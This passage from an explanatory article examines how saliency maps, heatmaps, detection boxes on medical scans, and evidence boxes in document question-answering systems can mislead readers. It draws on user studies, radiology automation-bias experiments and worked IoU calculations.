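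According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), noise in a photograph can also change the patches' sizes and therefore the marked areas. Its method lets users outline objects by hand instead, which helps test whether a skin lesion as a whole matters to the model. But if the highlighted patch then fits the lesion perfectly, that is because the user drew the outline. The *image segmentation* guide for VisuaLIME, another LIME library, recommends trying several methods on sample images, so users often choose by what looks right.

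### Showing only the best patches

Many LIME pictures show only a few patches. In the example above, a picture with just the two most positive patches would show the dog's head and body. It would leave out the cat's head, which has the second-largest weight in the table, and the reader would think that nothing in the image lowered the model's score for "dog".

Maps commonly show only the positive areas. According to LIME's documentation, the image examples from its original paper keep only the most positive parts. The R version of LIME, as described in R Documentation's *plot_image_explanation*, hides negative patches and positive patches with weights below 0.02 by default. If the user asks for negative patches, it draws them in red and the positive ones in blue. AUCMEDI can make a separate map of only the patches that count against a class. A reader who saw such a map without its title could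 easily mistake it for a map of the evidence in favour.

An image that shows both positive and negative areas can still mislead if the size of the coloured area is set in advance. VisuaLIME adds patches in order of weight until they cover a chosen share of the photograph (20% in its introductory example). If the user picks a colour for each sign, it divides that share evenly between positive and negative patches. The image may therefore show as much red as green even when almost nothing in the photograph counted against the class.

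A stronger colour may not mean that a patch has more weight. VisuaLIME's developers say they wrote their own library partly because the original LIME bases a patch's opacity on the brightest colour value in that part of the photograph, not on the patch's weight. If so, a strong green would mean only that the photograph is bright there.

### One set of scores, six pictures

Whoever draws a pixel map has to choose how to show positive and negative scores and how to handle extreme ones. Captum can show signed, positive-only, negative-only or absolute values. By default, it also clips the highest scores, up to 2% of the total attribution (not 2% of the pixels), and gives them all the strongest colour.

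In a made-up map for "dog", a glint in the dog's eye is a single pixel with a score of 40. The other 250 pixels of the dog's head score 8 each, 100 pixels of the cat's head score −6 each, and 300 pixels of lawn score 0.8 each. All other pixels score 0. Captum's calculation gives these values for colouring, where 1 and −1 are the strongest colours:

| Drawing | Glint | Dog's head | Cat's head | Lawn |
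|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, clipped | 1 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.10 |
| Positive only, clipped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Absolute, clipped | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Signed, not clipped | 1 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Positive only, not clipped | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Absolute, not clipped | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The signed, clipped picture shows a deep green dog and a fairly strong red cat. In the positive-only version, the cat disappears. With absolute values, both animals are blue, and a reader would probably conclude that the cat's head helped the model find a dog. Clipping keeps both animals from looking pale, but it hides that the glint scored five times as much as the pixels around it.

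Like Captum, Seldon's image function uses absolute values with clipping by default. Absolute values are a reasonable way to show which pixels the output is sensitive to, but only a signed drawing, of the three, shows which areas count for or against a class. Two of Captum's other modes, which darken the photograph or make it transparent where scores are low, can't show both signs at once.

### Did the tests measure the scores or the drawing?

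These choices became part of a dispute about whether attribution maps depend on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map explains the network, this should change it drastically. They also trained networks on random labels, which should make the maps useless for finding the original objects. Some methods failed these tests, and the researchers compared them to edge detection. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that passes only positive gradients back through the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that its map became noisier, but the edges stayed clear throughout.

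Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the developers of integrated gradients, replied in 2018 to early results from the same group. They argued that maps from trained and random networks had looked alike because the comparison ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that integrated gradients had to score as zero because they were equal to the baseline. They reported that the scores from the two networks were uncorrelated after both problems were corrected.

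Ignoring the signs of attribution scores can make different maps look the same. Suppose a trained network gives four pixels scores of +4, −4, +1 and −1, and a random network gives them +4, +4, +1 and +1. The correlation between the two sets is 0. Without the signs, both sets are 4, 4, 1 and 1, and the correlation is 1. Adding a thousand black background pixels that score 0 in both maps would also make the maps look more alike. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel and the baseline, so the object's outline can appear even when the gradients are random.

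The reply is convincing for integrated gradients, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that earlier versions of the sanity checks had given significantly different and more extreme results. The reply doesn't work for Guided Backpropagation, which kept its edges in the later version too. It also does little to help someone who has only the picture. If the software draws absolute values, a map from a random network may still look like an explanation, even though the signed scores would have shown that it wasn't one.

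### An experiment with three kinds of map

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation in a study of 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw only one kind of map. For each of 12 classes, they studied three photographs with their maps, estimated what percentage of that class the network classified correctly, and predicted its success on six more.

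| Map | Average error in the estimated percentage | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

The Grad-CAM group's estimates were significantly better than those of both other groups, but its predictions were significantly better only than the LIME group's. Guessing would get 50% of predictions wrong, so none of the maps helped much. People trusted all three about equally and were about equally satisfied with them.

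LIME's last place doesn't show whether people understand negative areas, because the instructions for all three groups explained only how to recognise important and less important parts. The LIME group learned that the software highlights important segments and leaves the others unchanged. The instructions didn't mention evidence against a class, so participants could not have known if any highlighted segment had a negative weight.

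The photograph was also clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps, only faintly visible behind the LIME maps and absent behind the Guided Backpropagation maps. Every group saw the original photograph above the map, but Kares and colleagues accept that the overlay may have saved the Grad-CAM group some effort. To test signed displays fairly, researchers would show different groups the same scores, with or without the negative areas, and ask what those areas mean.

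Kares and colleagues also rated the maps with seven computational measures, such as how fast the class probability falls when the software blacks out the highest-scoring pixels first. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven, although the edges in its maps remained when the model's weights were randomised in the sanity checks. Grad-CAM, which helped people most, did best on two.

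## Boxes, outlines and heatmaps on medical images

A heatmap on a chest X-ray may show where a program detected an abnormality rather than attribution scores, which show what influenced a classifier. Many of the programs hospitals use detect particular abnormalities, such as lung nodules, and colour or outline the places where they find one. Researchers use very similar colours to show attribution scores on scans. People usually study heatmaps of dogs and horses to evaluate the model, but radiologists have to assess a patient. They can see the scan for themselves, so a misleading mark only does harm if it changes what they conclude from the scan.

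### What a mark on a scan stands for

Suppose a program marks a faint shadow in the right lung. There are at least three things the mark could mean:

| Type of mark | How the program produces it | What a strong colour or high number means |
|---|---|---|
| Detected finding | A detector locates the shadow and scores it | The detector gives a high score to an abnormality here |
| Area of influence | The program covers the shadow and runs a classifier again | Covering this area changes the output a lot |
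| Prompt to look again | The program marks every region above a low cut-off | This region is more suspicious than others, but may well be normal |

Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, used a commercial detector for chest X-rays. It gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100%, and its heatmap shows high scores in red and low ones in blue. Blue therefore marks a possible abnormality, unlike on a typical Grad-CAM picture.

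Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed radiologists maps of what influenced a network's malignancy score. The software made each map by covering one small block of a lung scan at a time and recording how much the score changed. But the researchers told the radiologists that the colours, from blue to red, showed a low to high probability of abnormality, which is different from influence on the score. Covering a normal blood vessel might also change the score a lot, and a radiologist who followed the instructions would then take the red vessel for a probable abnormality.

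Prompts differ from detected findings mainly in their cut-off. The mammography software in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) marks every region that scores at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. A region that scores 10 is worth another look, but the mark is not a diagnosis.

Readers can respond to the same mark in different ways. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) describes why trainee radiologists changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. Some had overlooked a finding that the software highlighted, while others trusted the software more than their first judgement. The two reasons were about equally common, but only the first group used the mark as a prompt to look again. When trainees changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the software.

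### Outline, heatmap or both?

Hong and colleagues compared three ways of showing the same detections. One version drew a line around each finding and printed the confidence score beside it, another showed the score as a colour, and the third combined the two. Five trainee radiologists read 249 chest X-rays from a South Korean emergency department, once with each version. The order was random, with at least a month between sessions.

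The researchers measured sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays on which a trainee correctly identified an important abnormality, and specificity, the share of normal X-rays that a trainee called normal. They also counted the individual abnormalities the trainees found, because an X-ray can have more than one.

| Display | Sensitivity | Individual abnormalities found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
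| Outline | 68.2% | 63.9% | 75.2% |
| Heatmap | 70.3% | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| Both | 71.5% | 67.5% | 77.0% |
| Software without a reader | 84.6% | 81.4% | 77.8% |

Sensitivity was significantly higher with the heatmap and outline together than with the outline alone (*p* = 0.007). Sensitivity with the heatmap alone didn't differ significantly from either, although trainees found more individual abnormalities with the heatmap than with the outline (*p* = 0.043). Specificity was between 89.0% and 89.4% for all three versions, so the better displays didn't noticeably increase false alarms.

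The differences were small. Adding the heatmap to the outline produced a gain of 3.3 percentage points, which means each trainee correctly read about five more of the 162 X-rays with an important abnormality. The outline also came with a number, so the comparison wasn't only between lines and colours. Hong and colleagues think that colour draws attention to a finding, but that readers may neglect findings in blue and the outline makes these harder to ignore. They warn that the score isn't a reliable guide to the probability of an abnormality, so a blue finding may deserve more attention than its colour suggests.

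Whether the trainees accepted a mark made a bigger difference than how the mark looked. The software alone correctly identified about 137 of the 162 abnormal X-rays, but the trainees averaged only about 116 even with the best display. The average trainee must therefore have rejected or overlooked correct marks on at least 21 X-rays. The trainees were also right to reject many other marks, because the software's specificity was only 70.1%. Overall, the software and the trainees were about equally accurate.

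All three sessions had marks, so the experiment can't show whether any of them was better than none. In *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* (2023), Tang, Lai and colleagues had radiologists look for lung nodules and masses on chest X-rays, either unaided or with AI output. The output was text alone, text with a confidence score, or text with a score and marks on the image. Text alone significantly improved detection. It may have had an advantage over the other formats because the radiologists had only 25 seconds per case, which is little time to study a more complex display.

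Tang and colleagues recommend testing how well people perform with an interface rather than relying only on their preferences. Hong and colleagues' results support this advice, though with only five trainees. Three of them preferred the combined display, which also had the best results, but the trainees rated it the most tiring to look at. A few experimental sessions can't show how it would work over a full day of reading X-rays.

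Text also did better than a heatmap in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025). The 94 participants were radiographers, who take X-rays, and radiography students. They decided whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality, first without help, then with a heatmap, and finally with the software's verdict and percentage confidence. Accuracy on abnormal X-rays fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap and rose to 72.4% after the verdict. Both changes were significant.

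When the software was right, the heatmap left readers' accuracy unchanged at 49.2%, while the verdict raised it to 62.6%. The heatmap probably didn't help because it came without the verdict. A network can use the same part of a wrist as evidence for or against a fracture, and a reader who sees only a bright patch can't tell which.

This experiment was a hard test for any display. The software was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and over 40% of the participants used a mobile phone, on which a hairline fracture is difficult to see. Participants also always saw the verdict last, after they had seen the X-rays more than once. Still, the result suggests that software should never show a heatmap without stating which output it explains.

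### A box when the software is wrong

Between 2020 and 2022, six radiologists in Rhode Island read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They had no AI output the first time. In the other three sessions, they believed they were testing different AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results and deliberately made 12 of them wrong. These three sessions used the same AI results but differed in whether the radiologists believed the hospital would keep the AI result on file, and in whether a box marked the suspicious area.

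| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was wrongly "normal" | False alarms when the AI result was wrongly "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results clearly misled the radiologists, with or without a box. But when the result stayed on file, they missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes than in the session without (*p* = 0.04). This is surprising because boxes appeared only when the AI result was "abnormal", and the result for these cancers was "normal", so they had no box in either session.

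The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on the images without one. The order of the sessions could also explain the result, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing each X-ray for the fourth time. There were also only four such cancers, and the analysis included only five radiologists because a sixth had seen through the cover story. That gives 20 readings per session, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% is two or three readings.

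The false alarm rate was slightly lower with boxes, but the difference wasn't significant. Boxes might be expected to help more with false alarms, because the reader can check the marked place and find nothing there. These X-rays were hard to judge anyway. Even without AI, the radiologists asked for a CT scan for about half of them. The experiment is much better evidence that wrong results affect readers than that boxes protect them.

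### Does a tight box mean a confident model?

If the software draws a box, readers may take its size as information. Suppose a nodule is 20 millimetres across. A square box with 24-millimetre sides fits it closely, while one with 48-millimetre sides has four times the area and might also include a rib and a blood vessel. A reader could take the larger box to mean less certainty that there is a nodule, less certainty about where it is, or a larger finding. But the box may be larger only because the people who drew the boxes in the training data left a wide margin.

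Detectors usually produce a box's coordinates and its confidence score as separate outputs, so a tight box can have a score of 40% and a loose one 95%. Even when a loose box reflects uncertainty about the location, the confidence that something is there may be high. This is common with pneumonia, which often has no clear edge, so a loose box may be the most accurate one possible.

In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. The tool stated a random confidence level between 65% and 94%. One group saw labelled boxes on the X-ray, and the other saw a typical example of the same diagnosis from another patient. Three radiologists had prepared these explanations, deliberately making the boxes tighter for confidence levels of 80% or more.

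When the advice was right, physicians gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with example images. The biggest difference was for a rib fracture, which 64% diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with an example image. This makes sense, because an example of someone else's fracture doesn't show where to look. When the advice was wrong, physicians were correct only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with example images, and the difference wasn't significant. Physicians with boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong.

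Physicians who weren't radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only when the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did better with boxes only when it was low. The experiment doesn't show that tight boxes persuade people with less training, because whenever the boxes became tighter, the stated confidence also rose and the example images in the other group became more typical of the diagnosis. Any of these changes could have affected the comparison.

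To isolate the effect of tightness, researchers would have to show readers tight and loose boxes with the same stated percentage and ask what they think the size means. Until then, it seems safest to use the same margin for all boxes and print the confidence as a number, so that readers don't have to guess it from the box.

### The reader supplies the finding

Readers still have to decide what is inside a mark, even when it is perfectly placed. Gandomkar and colleagues tested how much radiologists agree on this. At a radiology conference in 2019, 36 radiologists looked at 20 lung scan images, half of which showed cancer, along with heatmaps from a network that had misclassified five of the images. The radiologists drew rectangles around the relevant areas and described each in their own words, producing 1,009 descriptions of 41 areas.

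Only five areas (12%) received the same main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", from every radiologist who described them. Most of the areas with almost perfect agreement were blood vessels. The disagreement was smaller than the 12% figure suggests, because each area had about 25 descriptions and a single different label ruled out full agreement. Even if each radiologist independently had a 95% chance of choosing the usual label, all 25 would agree only about 28% of the time.

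Average agreement gives a better idea of how much the radiologists differed. Among images the network had classified correctly, it was 72% for benign ones and 70% for cancers. It was only 50% for cancers the network had missed, although this difference wasn't significant. The radiologists also saw just one slice of each scan. A vessel that runs straight through a slice looks round, much like a nodule, and radiologists normally tell the two apart by scrolling through neighbouring slices.

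The disagreement still matters for judging the network. The network seems to have found a cancer if a radiologist takes a red spot for an irregular nodule, but seems to have made a mistake if another takes it for a vessel. The map supports both conclusions equally well because it shows where the network responded but not what it responded to, as with a heatmap over a photograph. As with coloured words, readers will probably assume that the model used whatever they would have looked at themselves.

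The radiologists' labels may also depend on what they know about the output. In this experiment, they knew how the network had classified each image. They used words associated with cancer, such as "lobulated", more often for the three benign images that the network had misclassified as malignant than for the other benign images. The AI output may have influenced them, as Gandomkar and colleagues suggest. But those images may also have looked more suspicious, which would explain the network's errors too. To separate these explanations, radiologists would have to describe the areas before learning the output.

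Gandomkar and colleagues propose adding descriptions to the maps by matching them with existing radiology reports. The descriptions would at least make it clear which structure each map refers to, but they wouldn't show that the network used the features they describe. A map labelled "nodule with irregular edge" could therefore make readers more certain that the network used the irregular edge, even though nobody has tested this.

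### When no mark looks like "all clear"

Readers also have to interpret unmarked regions of a scan, which may have scored below the detector's cut-off. Suppose a detector gives three regions scores of 62, 12 and 4. It marks only the first region if the cut-off is 15, but also marks the second if the cut-off is lowered to 10. The second region can therefore look clear or suspicious on the same scan, depending on the cut-off. The program that Hong and colleagues tested had a default cut-off of 15%.

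The software may also not be designed to find a particular abnormality. Hong and colleagues describe their program as a detector for nodules, infiltration (such as pneumonia) and pneumothorax (air around the lung). Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) isn't on this list, yet it was the second most common important abnormality among their patients. A reader who doesn't know the list could easily assume that the program had checked for effusion and found none. Finally, the software can miss an abnormality that it is designed to find.

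Taib and colleagues studied such misses. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with AI support while cameras recorded their eye movements. The researchers had deliberately included many cases where the software was wrong: 14 cancers that it missed and 14 mammograms without cancer that it marked as suspicious.

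For the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader found 10 of these 14 cancers unaided but only five or six with the software. For the mammograms with false marks, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the marks didn't make readers raise more false alarms.

One of these mammograms, reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, had three false marks, two scored 35 out of 100 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. Perhaps a score of 35 seemed low enough to reassure them, in which case a mark can make a region look *less* suspicious than it would without one.

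For cancers the software missed, readers' eye movements changed only slightly, from 0.47 fixations per second without AI to 0.44 with it. Over a 25-second reading, that is a difference of less than one fixation. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), connect the undetected cancers with reduced search effort, but the change seems too small to be the whole explanation. Readers may also have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark. Some may have been distracted by a mark elsewhere, since a cancer counted as missed if the software failed to mark the correct area, even if it marked another.

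The order of the sessions is a problem here too, because every reader worked without AI first. If the readers had become less willing to recall patients for more tests by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is what happened. But the readers' fixations changed when the software was wrong and not when it correctly marked a cancer. This is evidence against that explanation, because a general change in how they worked should have affected both.

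Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar but smaller shift across a much larger set of mammograms. Half of the women had cancer, which made radiologists recall far more of them than in normal screening. Adding an AI verdict and marks on the image lowered sensitivity from 81% to 75% and raised specificity from 67% to 86%. The researchers had calibrated the AI output for normal screening, where cancer is rare, so it probably made radiologists less willing to recall women. But these radiologists also did the readings without AI first.

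Looking less at unmarked areas isn't always harmful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers and colleagues, 2025) also tracked readers' eyes, on 150 mammograms, half with cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists spent more time on the areas the software had marked and less on the rest of the breast. They became slightly better at rating cancers as more suspicious than healthy tissue, and Hall (2025) reports no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. If most of the marks are right, it makes sense to spend more time on them. Taib and colleagues chose their cases to show what happens when the marks are wrong, so the 32-point drop doesn't estimate how many cancers radiologists would miss in everyday screening.

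Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to reduce missed cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding more marks. Readings took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. The two aims conflict, because the easiest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the cut-off, which adds marks. A simpler measure, untested in these experiments, would be to print the cut-off and the detectable findings on every image, including those without marks.

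### A heatmap beside wrong advice

When AI advice is wrong, a heatmap might help radiologists notice the error, or it might make the advice more convincing. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested this in a 2026 experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps.

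The advice was a category similar to those in BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image is. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the categories by one step. When the radiologists saw the changed advice before making their own assessment, they followed it in 36.1% of cases, but this fell to 17.8% with heatmaps. The drop was largest among the least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0%. With heatmaps, the most experienced still followed the wrong advice in about one in six cases.

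This result is more encouraging than those for heatmaps on photographs, but there are two reasons for caution. The session with heatmaps came last, when the radiologists had already read each mammogram twice. The errors may also have been unusually easy to spot. If the researchers changed only the category, the heatmap still reflected the model's original output, so a reader might have seen a heatmap with nothing suspicious in it beside advice that the breast was suspicious. When a real model makes a mistake, the wrong advice and the heatmap come from the same calculation, so the heatmap may well highlight the area that caused the mistake and make the wrong advice look justified.

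A heatmap doesn't guarantee that radiologists will reject an AI's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* shows that the product's interface could display the result as a heatmap. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment wasn't designed to test heatmaps, so these results don't show whether the radiologists would have done better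 or worse without them.

Pesapane and colleagues suggest that radiologists should read each scan and record their own impression before seeing any AI output. This would stop a mark from steering their first look, and the record would show when they changed their minds. But in their experiment, when radiologists assessed the scan first and the advice came without a heatmap, they still changed a correct assessment to match wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, only slightly less than the 36.1% when the advice came first.

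## Boxes around the evidence for an answer

Some systems that answer questions about documents return an evidence region with each answer, usually a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supposedly supports it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a 40-page contract usually hasn't read it, and may be asking to avoid reading it. The box lets them check one paragraph instead of 40 pages.

These systems pass each page as an image to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. They can box evidence in a screenshot the same way. In a video, the system also has to mark when the evidence appears, and IoU can be computed over time as well as area. If a person holds up a ticket from second 10 to second 20 and the system marks seconds 15 to 25, the two intervals share 5 seconds and together cover 15, so their IoU is one third.

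What an evidence box reveals about the model depends on how the software produced it.

### Coordinates that the model writes

The simplest method is to ask the model to write the corners of the box as part of its answer. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general-purpose models this way on single pages, telling them to add a box at the end of each sentence. One question was which country a postage stamp came from, and several models correctly answered South Africa. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-38B, two models from the same family, put their boxes in almost the same place, with an IoU of 0.86. The older InternVL2.5-8B gave the same answer, but its box ran from 500 to 550 across and from 600 to 650 down. These round numbers look like a guess, and the box doesn't touch the other two if all three models used the same units.

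Language models write from left to right, so a box at the end of a sentence can't have influenced the words before it. The model may have located the stamp internally before it wrote anything, but the coordinates don't prove this. They only show which area the model cites as support.

A model can also box the evidence for an answer that it didn't work out. In another test, De Grandis and colleagues gave the models the correct answer and asked only for the box. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 29.1 out of 100, compared with 21.1 when it had to locate the evidence from the question alone. Missing and superfluous boxes both lower the score. A reader can't tell from the finished page alone whether the model found the answer in the box or started with the answer and looked for a suitable box.

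### Boxes found by matching a quotation

The model can instead quote its evidence word for word, and other software can then locate the quotation on the page. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) used a layout parser, a program that divides each page into blocks such as paragraphs, tables and captions. A typical document had 388 blocks. A second model turned every quotation and a picture of every block into vectors. The software then paired quotations with blocks to maximise the total similarity, with no two quotations sharing a block. The outline of the matching block became the evidence box.

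The reader can check whether the quoted words are in the box. If they are, the document contains that text, although the model may have picked the quotation only after settling on an answer. If they aren't, the box can be misleading. The matching step always returns some block, so even an invented quotation gets a plausible-looking box. Liu and colleagues suggest that the software could use the similarity score to decide when to return nothing.

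Quotations also work badly for pictures. The researchers told the models to quote a figure's caption or notes, but some figures have neither. In one case, a model described a chart in its own words, and the software boxed a heading on the previous page.

### Boxes drawn by a separate component

Some systems divide the work between several models. In *AttriSwarm* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a leading model splits the question into narrower ones, and other components search for suitable pages. Additional models each receive one page and one question, decide whether the page is relevant and box the evidence on it. The leading model then gets the relevant pages with their boxes, writes the answer and chooses the pages to cite.

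Here the box exists before the answer, so the leading model had the marked region available when it wrote the answer. But the model also had the rest of the page, and may have used something outside the box.

In such a system, answers can improve while the boxes get worse. Zhao and colleagues tested AttriSwarm with GPT-5.1 as the leading model and changed only the model that draws the boxes. Replacing the small Qwen3-VL-4B with GPT-5.1 in that role raised answer accuracy on a set of long documents from 48.6% to 66.3%, but lowered the boxes' average overlap with the reference boxes (IoU) from 0.21 to 0.16. GPT-5.1 was nevertheless better at picking the right pages.

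Another kind of component can measure whether a region affected an answer. De Grandis and colleagues did this to choose the reference boxes for their dataset. Their software covers one region at a time and calculates

score = log(perplexity with the region covered) − log(perplexity with the full page).

An answer's perplexity is exp(−average log-probability of its tokens), so it rises as the answer becomes less likely. Suppose the answer has two tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 80% with the full page. The perplexity is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If covering a table lowers both probabilities to 20%, the perplexity rises to 5, and the table's score is log(5 / 1.25) = 1.39. If covering a paragraph lowers them only to 75%, the paragraph's score is 0.06. The researchers discarded examples in which no region scored at least 0.1 or the best region wasn't clearly ahead of the next.

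A box from this method is based on an attribution score, so it does support a conclusion about influence. That conclusion applies to the model the researchers tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and to an answer they gave it. To see whether the boxes also mattered to another model, the researchers covered the selected region and measured how likely the answer was. It became less likely in 98.8% of the examples for Qwen2.5 and in 88.9% for a model from the InternVL family. For both models, the average drop was about four times the drop from covering a random region.

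However, masking can miss evidence that appears more than once. If a number is in both a table and the text below it, the model can still find it when the software covers either one. Both regions may then score close to zero, even though the model needed one of them.

### The size of a box is often a rule

If an answer is a single number in a table, a system could box the number, its row or the whole table. The system often makes this choice by following an instruction the reader never sees.

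De Grandis and colleagues tell models to box the entire paragraph, table or figure that contains the evidence. The AttriSwarm instructions for slides call for the complete visible table or chart, including headers, axes and legend, and warn against thin crops. In *ConceptFormer*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask for the header and the relevant rows or columns of a table, and for larger boxes when the model is unsure. *ScreenQA* (Hsiao, Zubach and colleagues, 2022), a collection of questions about screenshots of phone apps, instead collects minimal answers.

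| Instructions | Likely box for a number in a table |
|---|---|
| De Grandis and colleagues | The whole table |
| Zhao and colleagues (AttriSwarm) | The whole table with its headers |
| Peng and colleagues | The header and the row, or a larger area |
| Hsiao and colleagues (ScreenQA) | The number |

All four boxes could be correct answers to the same question, so a box around the whole table doesn't mean that the model used every cell or couldn't locate a specific row.

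Models can also learn such a rule from examples. When De Grandis and colleagues trained models on their dataset, they left the size instructions out of the prompt because they expected the models to learn the sizes from the reference boxes. A developer who uses one of these models may get boxes around whole tables without asking for them.

If software finds the box by matching a quotation, the layout parser determines the box's size, so a three-word quotation gets the same box as a three-sentence quotation from the same paragraph.

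Under the ConceptFormer instructions, doubt makes the boxes larger, but a large box could just as well mean that the evidence is a large chart. A reader may take a tight box as a sign of confidence, as with boxes on medical images, and would be partly right. The ambiguity doesn't harm readers here, because the boxes only help to train a program that searches for pages.

Without a rule, people also disagree on how large an evidence box should be. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier dataset in which annotators drew the boxes freely, and the IoU between different annotators' boxes was only 0.50.

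### One number, three boxes

A small calculation shows how much these rules affect a system's score. Suppose the answer is in a table cell 40 units wide and 10 high. Its row is 400 wide and 10 high, and the table is 400 wide and 200 high. The areas of the cell, row and table are 400, 4,000 and 80,000 square units. Each smaller box lies entirely inside the larger ones, so the IoU of any two boxes is the smaller area divided by the larger.

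| Box from the system | IoU with the cell | IoU with the row | IoU with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Row | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Table | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 |

Boxes around the cell, the row and the table all contain the answer. But tests of evidence boxes commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5 with the reference box, so a system that boxes the row would fail if the reference box is the cell or the table. A box around the cell has an IoU of only 0.005 with the table, close to the 0 it would get on the wrong page.

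A box can also pass the test without containing the answer. If the reference is the whole table, a box over its upper half has an IoU of exactly 0.5 and counts as correct, even if the answer is in the lower half.

Such mismatches occurred in the documents that Liu and colleagues used, where the parser's blocks could match at most 88.2% of the reference regions at this threshold. For most of the rest, one of the blocks contained the evidence but was the wrong size. A system's boxes may therefore score low partly because the system and the test follow different rules.

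### What each size helps a reader check

A box around a single cell lets the reader quickly confirm that the number in the answer is on the page, but it doesn't show what the number means. If the model took the sales figure for 2023 instead of 2024, the boxed number still matches the answer, even though it is the wrong figure. The row shows which company or product the number belongs to, and only the header shows the year and the unit.

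A box around the whole table includes all of this, but the reader has to search for the number, and the table in the example could have 200 cells. The box is also the same whether the model read the right row or the wrong one, so it doesn't show which number the model took.

Some questions need the larger box because the answer depends on a comparison. In an example from the AttriSwarm paper, the question is which president had the highest approval rating in a certain month of the third year of his second term. A bar chart on the slide shows Eisenhower at 67% and Obama at 47%. A system that processed all the pages at once answered "Obama" and put a box around Obama's bar. Someone who looks only inside this box sees a real approval rating for the right month and may well accept the answer. A box around the whole chart would also show Eisenhower's taller bar.

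When the evidence is a paragraph, the box can also be too small or too large. If it covers only half a sentence, it may leave out a condition such as "unless the tenant agrees in writing". If it covers a whole page, the reader still has to do most of the searching.

People seem to prefer boxes that are too large to boxes that are too small. In *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, Strafforello and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 70 people about boxes around objects in photographs. When two boxes had the same IoU, participants tended to prefer the larger one. For example, if an object covers 100 square units, a box of 200 around it and a box of 50 inside it both have an IoU of 0.5, but the smaller box cuts off half the object.

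This fits the earlier finding that people tolerate heatmaps that spill over an object better than heatmaps that cover too little of it. But the survey was about objects, which have visible edges, unlike the evidence for an answer. A preference for larger boxes also doesn't show that people find more errors with them.

### Right answers with wrong boxes

A model can answer correctly and still box the wrong evidence. Ma and colleagues call this *attribution hallucination*. They tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents averaging 41 pages each. Each model had to answer and draw boxes around the paragraphs, tables or figures that supported its answer.

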